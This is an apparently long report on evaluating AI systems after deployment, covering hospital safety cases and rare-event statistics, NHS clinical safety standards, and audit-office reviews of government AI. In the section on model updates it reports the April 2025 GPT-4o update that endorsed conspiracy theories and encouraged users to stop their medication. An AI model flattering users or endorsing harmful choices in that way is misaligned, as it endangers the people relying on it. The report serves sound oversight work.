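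When an indicator passes its limit, the hospital looks for the cause and recalculates the risk with the new figure. If the risk is still acceptable, the hospital revises the safety case and keeps using the tool. If not, it can restrict the tool, for example to letters for patients who take no regular medicines. It should withdraw the tool if no restriction makes the risk acceptable. Raising the limit to fit the results is justified only if someone can show that the extra harm is acceptable.

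### How safety indicators work for driverless cars

The most developed rules for this kind of check are in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces UL 4600's definition of a safety case to a British defence standard and notes that whoever writes the case must also define "safe". An evaluator should therefore check who chose the safety limits as well as whether the system met them.

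UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators*, each with a threshold. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the smoothness of a car's cornering as an example of a measure that doesn't qualify, because it may have little to do with crashes. In the hospital, the number of letters drafted and doctors' satisfaction would fail for the same reason. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) adds the exposure, which is the period or number of uses over which to measure. A limit of seven harmed patients means little unless it also specifies the number of letters, such as 30,000.

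Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as a car's unexpected switches into its fail-safe mode, can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that UL 4600 doesn't allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. The standard also requires companies to record which version of the system each measurement came from.

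Responses range from lowering the cars' speed or keeping them out of certain areas to taking the whole fleet out of service. How quickly a company must act depends on how many cars are on the road and how far the risk has risen.

A breached threshold means the claim has failed, but a claim can also fail without a breach, because no set of indicators covers everything. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators by looking for cases where harm occurred without a warning from any leading indicator. If seven of the hospital's patients came to harm while the pharmacist's samples looked normal, the hospital would know that its table was incomplete. The letters might have listed the right medicines but left out an allergy, for example.

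### What a year without harm can show

Suppose the hospital sends 30,000 letters and finds no harmed patients. The true risk could still be above zero. If each letter has a probability p of causing harm, the probability of no harm in n letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 30,000 letters, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. This is the rate claimed in the safety case, so a year without harm is just enough to support it. To support a claim of 1 in a million, the hospital would need 3 million letters without a harmful one, which would take a century.

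| Harmful events in 30,000 uses | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 7 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 2,300 |

Suppose the safety case predicted that three patients would come to harm, and seven did. When events are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count. If three are expected, the probability of k events is e⁻³ × 3ᵏ ÷ k!. The probabilities for 0 to 6 events add up to 96.6%, so seven or more would occur about 3% of the time if the prediction was right. One more event than predicted would be very weak evidence against the case. *A More Precise Definition* makes the same point about cars: if a safety case allows for one incident per 100 million kilometres, a single incident doesn't refute it.

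The 3% is right only if the prediction of three harmed patients is exact, which it isn't. Doctors found 45 of 50 planted errors, but with a sample that small, their true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. At that rate, the hospital would expect 6.6 harmed patients, and seven would be unsurprising. So the hospital should first check whether doctors are missing more errors than the exercise suggested. A safety case that gave a range for its prediction would make this easier to see.

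A limit of seven is also slow to detect an increase in risk. If the true risk doubled to six patients a year, the count would stay below seven in about six years out of ten. Lowering the limit would catch more of these cases but cause more false alarms. The tool should produce about 300 wrong drafts a year for every three harmed patients, so a monthly sample of drafts can serve as a leading indicator, revealing a change long before the injury count does.

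A hospital that tracks many indicators should also expect some false alarms. For most indicators, a sensible first response to an alarm is to take a larger sample. If the possible harm is severe, the hospital should suspend the tool while it takes that sample.

### Harm that nobody reports

These calculations assume that the hospital hears about every harmed patient. If staff report only a tenth of harmful events, a year with no reports gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, so as many as 30 patients could have been harmed.

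| Patients harmed in a year | Chance of no reports if staff report a tenth |
|---|---|
| 3 | 74% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 30 | 5% |

Under-reporting is well documented in health care. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, lists fear of the consequences, lack of time and a culture of working around software problems among the reasons. Staff may also not know where to report. The UK's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of problems with medicines and medical devices, including devices that use AI. Many clinicians don't know that it covers AI devices, according to *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of findings from a national commission on regulating medical AI.

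Errors in a letter are especially easy to miss, because a patient who takes the wrong dose at home may see a different doctor, who has no reason to suspect the software.

The hospital can estimate the share of events that staff report by reviewing a random set of patient records and checking how many of the harmful events it finds were already in the incident log. If the log contains one of ten such events, the estimate is 10%, though the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Staff probably report deaths more reliably than minor harm, so the estimate should come from events of similar severity to those in the safety case.

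Suppose a safety case predicted that three patients would come to harm in a year, and there were seven reports of harm. If all seven are genuine, at least seven patients came to harm, which is more than the case predicted. A manager may attribute the difference to better reporting, which raises the number of reports even when care is no more dangerous. That doesn't explain the difference, because the case predicted the number of patients harmed, not the number of reports.

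### When the supplier changes the model

Many AI products run on a language model that another company maintains. Lee and colleagues warn that such a model can change without notice and outside the control of the organisation using it, so the system in use may no longer be the one described in the safety case.

Suppose the hospital sends 20,000 letters without harm, the supplier updates the model, and another 10,000 letters go out without harm. The upper limit on the new version's rate of harm is 3 ÷ 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. The hospital can count all 30,000 letters only if it has good reason to think the update did not change the error rate. If the supplier updates the model every month, each version drafts about 2,500 letters, and the hospital can never show from harm alone that the current version's rate of harm is below about 1 in 830.

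It therefore needs other evidence, starting with a repeat of the 2,000-case test before each new version goes live. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a paper on autonomous systems, describes how to decide what else to redo. After a change, engineers class each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. They start with the doubtful claims that matter most for safety, allowing for the cost of new evidence, and decide whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

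After an update, both the 1% error rate for the letters and the claim that doctors correct 90% of errors would become uncertain, because a better model may make fewer mistakes but more plausible ones. If the error rate halved to 0.5% but doctors corrected only 80% of errors instead of 90%, the expected harm would still be three patients a year.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a harmful update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company had not identified the problem before release and reversed the update about a week later. A safety case based on tests of the previous version would have contained no evidence about the updated version.

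Research on keeping safety cases for general-purpose AI up to date is recent. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* still called for research on when and how to update them after deployment. For systems that keep changing, Lee and colleagues now offer a template that ties claims to live measurements, and they apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) considers AI agents, whose code, prompts and tools may change faster than people can revise a safety case by hand. It recommends keeping track of the events that invalidate part of the argument. The hospital could list such events before launch, including a new model, a new prompt, a new letter template and use on another ward.

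Choosing the limits is harder for companies that make general-purpose models than for a hospital that uses one, because the hospital knows what it uses the model for and can count the patients who come to harm. Engineers in other industries can derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that these are still missing for the most advanced AI.

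### When people stop checking

Suppose that after a year of mostly accurate drafts, doctors sign them faster and correct only 70% of errors. The tool still makes 300 errors a year, but the number that reach patients rises from 30 to 90, and the expected number of harmed patients rises from three to nine.

A manager who looks only at the hospital's count of corrections could miss this. Doctors used to correct 270 errors a year and now correct 210, so the manager may conclude that the tool has improved. The pharmacist avoids this mistake by comparing each sampled draft with the signed letter and counting the errors the doctor missed.

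Doctors may also find it harder to catch errors when errors are rare. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, reports that health professionals who gave evidence to the national commission linked a lack of AI training to a higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Training may help, but a training record shows only that a doctor attended. The hospital could instead repeat the exercise with planted errors every six months, using practice letters so that none reaches a patient. Doctors will probably be more careful in an exercise than at the end of a shift, so the results are better for spotting a decline in the share of errors they catch than for estimating that share in real work.

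How long each doctor has the letter open is an easier indicator to collect. A fall in the median from two minutes to 15 seconds would show that the check has changed, even if no one has been injured.

### Safety cases in the English NHS

Two national standards require safety cases for health software in England. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 to each organisation that puts the product into use. A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but every hospital has to write its own, because the risks depend on local staff and systems. Both standards require a hazard log and a *clinical safety officer*, a senior clinician trained in this work. NHS England says organisations also need to keep a log of safety incidents and should report important ones to the manufacturer and to the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service.

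The standards have a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. This is a weaker duty than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* suggests when it tells developers that following the standards is "legally required". Newer legislation allows a duty to comply, including for IT suppliers, and future versions of the standards are likely to use it.

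In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital technologies they used and how many had each safety case. Of the 204 that replied, 178 said how many technologies they used. Their answers added up to 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. The count covers health software in general, not just AI.

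| Safety cases on record | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 of 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 of 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only | 415 of 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 of 8,536 | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. Oskrochi and colleagues also estimate that more than 10,000 deployments have no documented assurance. They counted 5,982, and the larger number assumes that organisations that gave no figures on safety cases are like those that did. The true number could be higher, since some of the organisations that couldn't answer said they had no central register of clinical systems.

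The median organisation had both documents for 25.6% of its technologies, compared with 17.3% across all deployments, so organisations with many systems tended to do worse. But 13 organisations, including one with 50 systems, reported both documents for everything they used.

The organisations reported their own figures and understood the question differently. One counted only its "five core EPR [electronic patient record] systems". Hospital trusts' totals ranged from 3 to 1,115. A trust that counts only its most important systems will probably appear more compliant than one that counts everything.

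### Counting documents and testing them

The study measured whether safety cases existed, not whether they were right. If the hospital in the example had both documents, its letter tool would count as fully assured even if its doctors now missed 30% of errors. Oskrochi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe safety cases that were barely altered templates, that nobody had updated after the system changed, or that one organisation had copied from another.

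In *How tick-box compliance risks patients’ lives*, Mawson (2026), a clinical safety officer who runs a consultancy, makes a similar complaint about both manufacturers and the organisations that use their products. In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Flashman (2026) considers the standards the right tool but says organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement. These are the opinions of experienced practitioners, and neither gives a measured rate of bad safety cases.

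To measure the quality of safety cases, researchers could draw a random sample of those at least a year old. For each hazard, they would compare the predicted frequency with incident logs and a sample of patient records, and check whether staff still use the controls. Many hazard logs rate likelihood in words such as "low", so they would often have to ask the author for a number first. They might find that most predictions were sound or that most were too vague to test.

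In *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, Pavard (2026) objects to treating the study as proof of danger. Some manufacturers may have written a safety case that the hospital never requested or didn't keep. Staff may know the risks of an old system well and manage them without a formal document, in which case writing one now would take clinicians away from patients for little gain. Pavard also argues that hospitals waste effort by each assessing the same product, and that no published evidence shows that more clinical safety officers would improve patient outcomes.

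The first objection is sound, and it affects the 70.1% directly, since a missing copy counts as a missing safety case. The argument about old systems is weaker, because staff can use a system for years without noticing that it is harming people. Oskrochi and colleagues cite a coding error in QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, that went undiscovered or uncorrected from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Problems with England's breast screening IT lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women. Neither case involved modern AI.

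Both sides have commercial interests. Two of the study's four researchers, Oskrochi and Grimes, sell clinical safety services or own a firm that does, and Pavard writes for a consultancy that helps companies meet the same standards. This is a reason to check the figures and arguments. Most of these can be checked, but the researchers have not published the data for each organisation.

### What NHS England is changing

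NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards between January and July 2025. All of them wanted the standards to remain mandatory. They also identified AI as a gap, called for stronger monitoring after launch and said the existing ways of securing compliance were insufficient. Part of the AI gap, according to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), is that the standards don't specify how to handle evidence of drift in a model's performance in a safety case or hazard log.

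A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026). NHS England plans to publish a report on the responses and on how it proposes to revise the standards. The 2018 versions apply until it issues new ones.

The 41 consultation questions in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* suggest what may change. One is whether the standards cover every phase of a product's life, and another is how to improve compliance and oversight. The question about AI is in the part on guidance, but NHS England expects changes to the standards themselves to come from a different part, so AI could end up in advice that organisations are free to ignore. No question is directly about whether organisations should compare the risks in a safety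 case with later events, although respondents could propose this as a missing requirement.

The consultation also asks whether old systems that are "proven in-use" should face fewer requirements. Years of use can be good evidence, but a lack of complaints isn't enough. The rare-event arithmetic shows that an organisation would have to supply the number of uses, the number of harmful events, an estimate of what share of harmful events staff report, and the dates of any major changes.

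A separate reform covers AI products that count as medical devices. The national commission published its report in September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the commission's view that current rules suit products that are "more static". The commission recommends continuous monitoring in real use and public access to safety information, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October (National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026)). To do the monitoring, hospitals will need staff and data that many of the trusts that bought chest X-ray software did not have.

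### Reports from the people affected

Patients can notice problems that a hospital has no indicator for. A patient knows whether the letter matches what the doctor said at the bedside, and a relative may notice that the tablets are the wrong colour. Flashman wants the NHS standards to include patients in the safety process and to connect reports of digital incidents with the national learning system.

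Dai and colleagues set out how to turn such reports into an evaluation. People affected by a particular system report their experiences, and an organisation combines the reports over time, having decided in advance what pattern will lead to action. One bad experience may be an accident, but many similar ones suggest a fault. The American vaccine reporting system works this way. Officials compare how often people report a condition after a vaccine with how often it normally occurs, and investigate if the reports are unusually frequent. They did this with reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination.

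Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They do describe an application to an AI scribe, a tool that writes up medical appointments. In it, staff report problems and include the scribe's text and their edits. Such reports could reveal, for example, that the scribe tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. A hospital could then warn its clinicians and tell the supplier what to fix.

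The letter tool could have the same fault. Suppose 10% of letters include a medicine whose dose changes from week to week, and 12 of 40 error reports concern these letters. If errors and reports were spread evenly, about four reports would concern these letters, and the chance of twelve or more would be less than one in a thousand, so the hospital should investigate. Patients may also read a complicated schedule more carefully and find more of its mistakes, which could explain the pattern.

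Reports can't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many people noticed a problem and said nothing. They also miss people who can't read the letter or don't know they can complain. Dai and colleagues point out that social media helped to expose the faulty ChatGPT update because the problem was widespread and made for entertaining posts. A fault that affects a few hundred patients with kidney disease is unlikely to spread that way.

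The hospital should therefore make reporting easy, for example by putting a phone number and a web link on every letter, and offer both in the languages its patients speak. When the reports suggest a problem with a particular kind of letter, a pharmacist can check a random sample of those letters. The hospital can then compare the error rate in the sample with the 1% in its safety case.

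## What audit offices can find out and what they have found

A hospital can compare its letters with its own safety case, but outsiders rarely get to see either. The journalists who investigated Smart Check had to let Amsterdam run their tests. Audit offices, by contrast, usually have a legal right to see the records of the bodies they audit. In the UK, the National Audit Act 1983 entitles the head of the National Audit Office (NAO) to any document reasonably needed for an examination, and to an explanation of it.

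The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has found uses of AI that don't appear in public lists. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. The public list could have included at most 61 of them, because the other 65 were too sensitive to report publicly or were research projects exempt from reporting.

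Audit offices also report to parliament, where members can demand answers from ministers and officials. The Dutch audit office published a review of government AI in October 2024, and by 8 November the responsible junior minister had answered a parliamentary committee's questions about it (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024). Auditors can also return years later to check whether a body did what it agreed to do.

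### Audits of controls and audits of results

In an audit of controls, auditors check whether a body followed the rules and managed its risks. At the hardship office, they would look for the signed approval, an up-to-date hazard log and evidence of the Friday skims. In an audit of results, they would find out whether urgent claimants now wait 8 days and how much of the change in waiting time the tool caused.

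The office could pass the audit of controls while urgent claimants still waited 12 days. It could also cut the wait to 8 days without anyone doing the skims, and then only the audit of controls would reveal the danger to claimants whom the tool misses.

The labels auditors give their audits don't always show what they examined. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024) describes performance audits as assessing whether policies have their intended effects and whether government works efficiently. But many performance audits of AI examine only how a body governs its systems.

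### A model audit: the Canadian tax agency's answers

*Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, is mostly an audit of results. Auditors asked the tax agency questions and marked the answers, a method that is easy to copy.

**Question and criteria.** The auditors wanted to know whether the agency's contact centres gave callers accurate information promptly. They took most of their criteria from existing commitments. Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises complete, accurate, clear and timely information, and the agency's own standard was to answer 65% of calls within 15 minutes.

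**Evidence.** The auditors used several sources, so they could compare the agency's account with what callers actually heard.

| Evidence | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Test calls by auditors | 167 calls | Waiting times and accuracy of general answers |
| Recordings of real calls | 153 calls | Accuracy of general answers and answers about a caller's own account |
| The agency's quality checks | 51 checks | Whether the agency noticed wrong answers |
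| Questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot | 6 questions | Accuracy compared with other public AI tools |

Only 18% of calls reached an agent within 15 minutes in 2024–25. In the test calls, agents correctly answered 17% of general questions about individual taxes, 56% about benefits and 54% about business taxes. Charlie, an AI tool, answered two of its six questions correctly, while the other AI tools got five right.

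Six questions are too few to measure a chatbot's accuracy. Two correct answers out of six are consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 78%. A chatbot that was right 70% of the time would still get two or fewer right in about one such test out of 14. The auditors also had no clear evidence that Charlie was less accurate than the agents. The agents averaged about 42% across the three subjects, so if the questions were equally hard, chance could easily explain the gap.

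The 17% covers only general enquiries, which made up about a fifth of the calls that agents answered, so it doesn't describe the average call. In the recordings, agents correctly answered about 93% of account-specific questions on individual taxes.

The audit is more convincing about the agency's own checks. Since 2019 the agency had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87%. In one case, its evaluator marked a call as accurate after assessing only one of the agent's answers, although the others were wrong. The agency also reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but it had surveyed fewer than 2% of answered calls and nobody who had failed to reach an agent. An outsider with only the published figures could not have discovered most of this.

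The Canada Revenue Agency agreed with every audit recommendation. None was about its chatbot, Charlie, but the agency's reply promised that a version built on generative AI would cover more topics. In the agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), officials accepted the findings but wanted to add "nuances" that they hoped would reassure Canadians. They also said the new chatbot would draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. When an MP asked about Charlie's score, Auditor General Karen Hogan confirmed that other AI tools had been more accurate, according to openparliament.ca.

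The agency upgraded Charlie in November 2025, within weeks of the audit. Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025) reports that the new version scored about 90% in tests before release. The old version had once scored 70% in the agency's own measurements. The agency could not say exactly how many questions the new version had answered correctly since its release.

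The 90% is therefore a new promise, and nobody has published a check of whether it holds in use. Auditors could mark the answers to 200 real questions chosen at random. If the true rate is 90%, their estimate should be within about 4 percentage points of it.

The auditors had examined the same call centres in 2017. The agency's standard then was to answer 80% of calls within two minutes, which it pursued by blocking many calls before they reached the queue. It later lowered the standard to 65% of calls within 15 minutes and met that only once in six years. It had also agreed in 2017 to improve its quality checks, but eight years later the auditors found that the checks still missed wrong answers.

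### Machine learning and benefit fraud in the UK

In 2020 the NAO reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims for Universal Credit advances, worth between £98 million and £147 million, over roughly 18 months. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* explains that the Department for Work and Pensions responded with several new controls, including the fraud model it uses on requests for advances.

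The model went live in May 2022. The NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) examines it as part of a wider audit of the department's work on overpayments. The auditors reviewed results but relied on the department's figures for the model itself.

The department estimates that the model saved £4.4 million over three years, about a thousandth of the £4.5 billion it attributes to all its counter-fraud work in that period. It has no estimate of the model's cost, because it can't separate this from its other spending on data analysis. Nobody can therefore tell whether the model costs more than the roughly £1.5 million a year it is estimated to save.

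The department's method for checking referrals is better. It mixes the model's high-risk cases with the random control group and removes the scores, so caseworkers don't know why they received a case.

The fairness check was narrower. The Equality Act protects nine characteristics, such as race, sex and disability, but the department could test only age because too few claimants had answered its optional equality questionnaire. It also looked at some other characteristics, including nationality. For each group, it compared the share of requests the model flagged with the share of those flags that caseworkers confirmed as fraud. The model flagged too many requests from people aged 45 and over and from people who weren't UK nationals.

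A referral typically delayed a payment by one day and required the claimant to find more evidence. The department concluded that using the model was still "reasonable and proportionate" and said it would try to improve it. If the control group is large enough, the department could also use it to estimate how often the model flags honest people in each group.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had more influence here than the audit alone. The department ran a fairness analysis in 2024 and kept the results private, saying only that they raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination". In January 2025, the committee asked the department to share the results. The department briefed members privately in June and published its next analysis in July.

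The same NAO report includes a good example of testing a promise. Under a separate programme, Targeted Case Review, staff check existing Universal Credit claims that simple rules mark as risky, and some chosen at random.

| Targeted Case Review | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, August 2022 to March 2025 | £525 million | £581 million |
| Share of reviewed claims that were wrong, 2024–25 | 24% | 20% |

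The programme cost about £358 million, so the auditors could compare its savings with its costs, which they could not do for the model. But the savings include an estimate of future overpayments prevented. The targeted reviews also found errors less often than the department's separate random checks, which found them in 24% of claims.

The department disputes that comparison, saying the reviews look for larger errors while the random sample counts any error over 10p. The objection is reasonable, and the department could settle it by using the same minimum error size for both.

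NAO's *Report on Accounts* (July 2026) shows that overpayments fell from 9.7% to 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in a year. Most of the fall came from a drop in earnings fraud, such as self-employed people declaring too little income. The advances model has a different purpose, so the fall isn't evidence that it works.

### Two Dutch reviews of government algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit audited the controls on nine algorithms. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the court had written its own after consulting many public bodies. The court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) includes this framework, which anyone can download and use.

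The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers both simple and complex algorithms, which the auditors chose because they were in use, affected the public and carried a high risk of misuse. It reports that three met all the basic requirements and that six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

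- The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely.
- The National Office for Identity Data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. It had outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what.
- The driver testing office met every requirement with a system that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive.

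The last result means the office had the right controls. It doesn't show that the system keeps unfit drivers off the road, or that it passes everyone who is fit.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the junior minister for digitisation promised immediate action. But the court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse.

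In its 2024 review, which was broader but less detailed, the court asked 70 organisations which AI systems they used or had used, and they listed 433. Every organisation replied, and 120 of the systems were in use, according to the full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) was a survey of controls with one question about results. It reports that organisations didn't know whether 35% of the systems in use were living up to expectations, sometimes because nobody had set any goals. The court relied on the organisations' own judgement, so the other 65% aren't proven successes. The organisations judged even the systems they had abandoned generously, saying that 58% of those had performed as expected or better.

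The court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because EU law places extra conditions on high-risk ones. An evaluator should therefore check the classification before accepting that a system needs little scrutiny.

### Audits of controls in Australia and the United States

In February 2025, Australia's national audit office (ANAO) published a report on AI at the Australian Taxation Office. It judged the tax office's arrangements "partly effective" in all three areas it examined: governance, the design and deployment of models, and monitoring and evaluation.

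The tax office had 43 models of its own in use in May 2024, and 74% had no completed data ethics assessment that August. The auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models it had introduced since July 2023. The office did some monitoring of its models for work-related expense claims but reported no baselines, so its reports couldn't show what difference the models had made.

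In its formal response, the tax office welcomed the report and called itself "a leading agency of data governance" (ATO, 2025). This is consistent with the findings, because an agency can be ahead of others and still not know whether its models work. The office accepted all seven recommendations and planned to have a common approach to monitoring its models by December 2026.

GAO's two 2026 reports also deal mainly with controls. For the first report, auditors asked ten parts of the US Department of Defense about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers.

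| Question about the selected system | Answers from the ten bodies |
|---|---|
| Would anyone continuously monitor its outputs after launch? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Had the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Did any of its requirements match the department's principles for responsible AI? | 4 said none did |

The department's council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and its responsible AI division had filled three of ten posts by February 2026. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the department agreed. The auditors warned that the ten systems can't represent the whole department, which had counted 378 systems. The answers also don't show whether any of the ten did its job.

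GAO found that the IRS's list of AI uses had grown from 10 in August 2022 to 126, but the list was incomplete and didn't always identify how a tool would help. If the agency never recorded an expected benefit, evaluators can't later check whether the tool delivered it. GAO also found that staff cuts had left the agency short of people to support or develop new tools.

The IRS's cost figures were incomplete too. One of its research units estimated that it spent more than $28 million on AI in the 2025 financial year. Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts* reports that the agency's estimates left out maintenance and some staff costs, and that the staff costs alone could add over 30%. A further review, reported in September 2026 in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026), found that the agency had hundreds of uses of AI and had not yet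 assessed the risks of some of them.

### How close each audit came to measuring results

| Audit | Type | Did auditors test the system's output themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, nine algorithms | Controls | No, they assessed each algorithm against basic requirements |
| Netherlands, AI across government | Controls, with a question about performance | No, organisations reported their own views |
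| UK, benefit overpayments | Results, with some controls | No, they used the department's figures for the model |
| Canada, tax agency's answers | Results, with some controls | Yes, but with only six questions for the chatbot |
| Australia, tax office | Controls | No |
| US, Pentagon | Controls | No |
| US, IRS | Controls | No |

Auditors have good reason to begin with controls, because a body that can't list its systems or say who is responsible for them is unlikely to have good data on results. But none of these audits used a comparison group that the auditors built themselves or estimated how much an AI system had changed an outcome for the public.

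### What limits an audit office

Few auditors are AI specialists. ANAO says it is examining governance first while it develops the skills to test AI tools more deeply. But some useful tests don't require those skills. The Canadian auditors, for example, needed only a telephone, a chatbot and a list of correct answers.

Testing a system from outside, by giving it cases and checking its answers, also helps when a supplier keeps its model secret. An audit office may have full access to a department's files and still learn little, because the department has never seen how the product works. The Dutch identity office was in roughly this position. It could have given its algorithm a few hundred photographs that experts had already judged and counted the mistakes. Contracts should also give auditors the right to see the supplier's test results, since that right is hard to obtain once the contract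 is signed.

Audits are slow compared with software. The UK fraud model had been in use for almost three and a half years when the NAO published its report. GAO closed its survey of the Pentagon in August 2025 and published the findings 14 months later. In Canada, the agency replaced the chatbot weeks after the audit, so the published score applies to a product no longer in use. An audit office can reduce this problem by publishing its questions and marking scheme, so that the agency or anyone else can repeat the test on each new version.

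Auditors also depend on records that the audited body created, so a right to see documents doesn't help if nobody measured the baseline. Audit reports can include both the auditors' own measurements and the audited body's estimates, so it's worth checking the source of each figure. The £4.4 million saving and the 17% accuracy rate both appear in audit reports, but the auditors measured only the accuracy rate themselves.

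Audit offices usually may not judge policy goals. The Canadian auditors may comment on how a policy works in practice but not on its merits, and UK law sets a similar limit. An audit office could have measured how many honest people Smart Check sent to investigators, but it could not have ruled on the Participation Council's objection that using an algorithm was disproportionate. Elected politicians have to decide that, though an auditor's figures would help them.

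Audit offices can recommend changes but usually can't order them. Nearly all the bodies in these audits agreed to the recommendations, as the Canadian tax agency had in 2017. An evaluator should treat each agreement as another promise, with a date and a result that would count as failure. The Australian tax office's monitoring plan is due this month, but ANAO's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* lists a further audit of the tax office's data and analytics only as something the auditors "could" do.

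### How audit offices are changing their methods in 2026

Under its AI strategy, the NAO plans a small number of case studies in 2026–27, consistent methods by 2027–29 and routine audits of AI from 2030 (NAO, 2026). A working group will decide what new methods and skills auditors need. In value-for-money audits, auditors will ask whether AI is improving outcomes, how public bodies manage bias and poor data, and whether poor data or old computer systems are preventing useful projects.

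Asking about outcomes would take the NAO further than most of the audits described here. But the timetable is slow, and a department that approves a system today could replace it several times before auditing AI becomes routine.

The NAO is also reconsidering how it judges benefit fraud. It has formally objected to the Department for Work and Pensions' accounts for 38 years in a row, because fraud and error in benefits other than the State Pension are well above its limit of 1% of spending. It now doubts that the department could get below 1% without redesigning the benefits or paying for far more checks, and is considering a higher limit. To help set that limit, auditors are examining Universal Credit's controls, the losses each one addresses and the evidence that they are cost-effective. That work would be a good opportunity to ask again what the advances model costs.

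GAO has a framework of key practices to help federal agencies, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, use AI responsibly. It covers design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. The office's new strategy, GAO (2026), is about its own use of AI and includes plans for governance, data and staff skills.

Using AI could make it practical for auditors to run larger tests of deployed systems. For example, they could put thousands of questions to a tax chatbot and have a language model compare each answer with the official guidance. They would still need to mark a random sample by hand, including answers the model had accepted, to find out how often the model misjudged an answer.

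## Why follow-up evaluations are rarely done and what has made them happen

Audit offices have mostly had to rely on figures from the bodies they audit, because those bodies have seldom studied what their AI systems changed. Often, no study was planned before launch, so nobody collected the data it would need.

### How rare they are

The best official figures cover large British government projects of every kind, from railways to computer systems. In 2019 only 8% of spending on these projects, £35 billion out of £432 billion, had robust evaluation plans, according to the National Audit Office's *Evaluating government spending* (2021).

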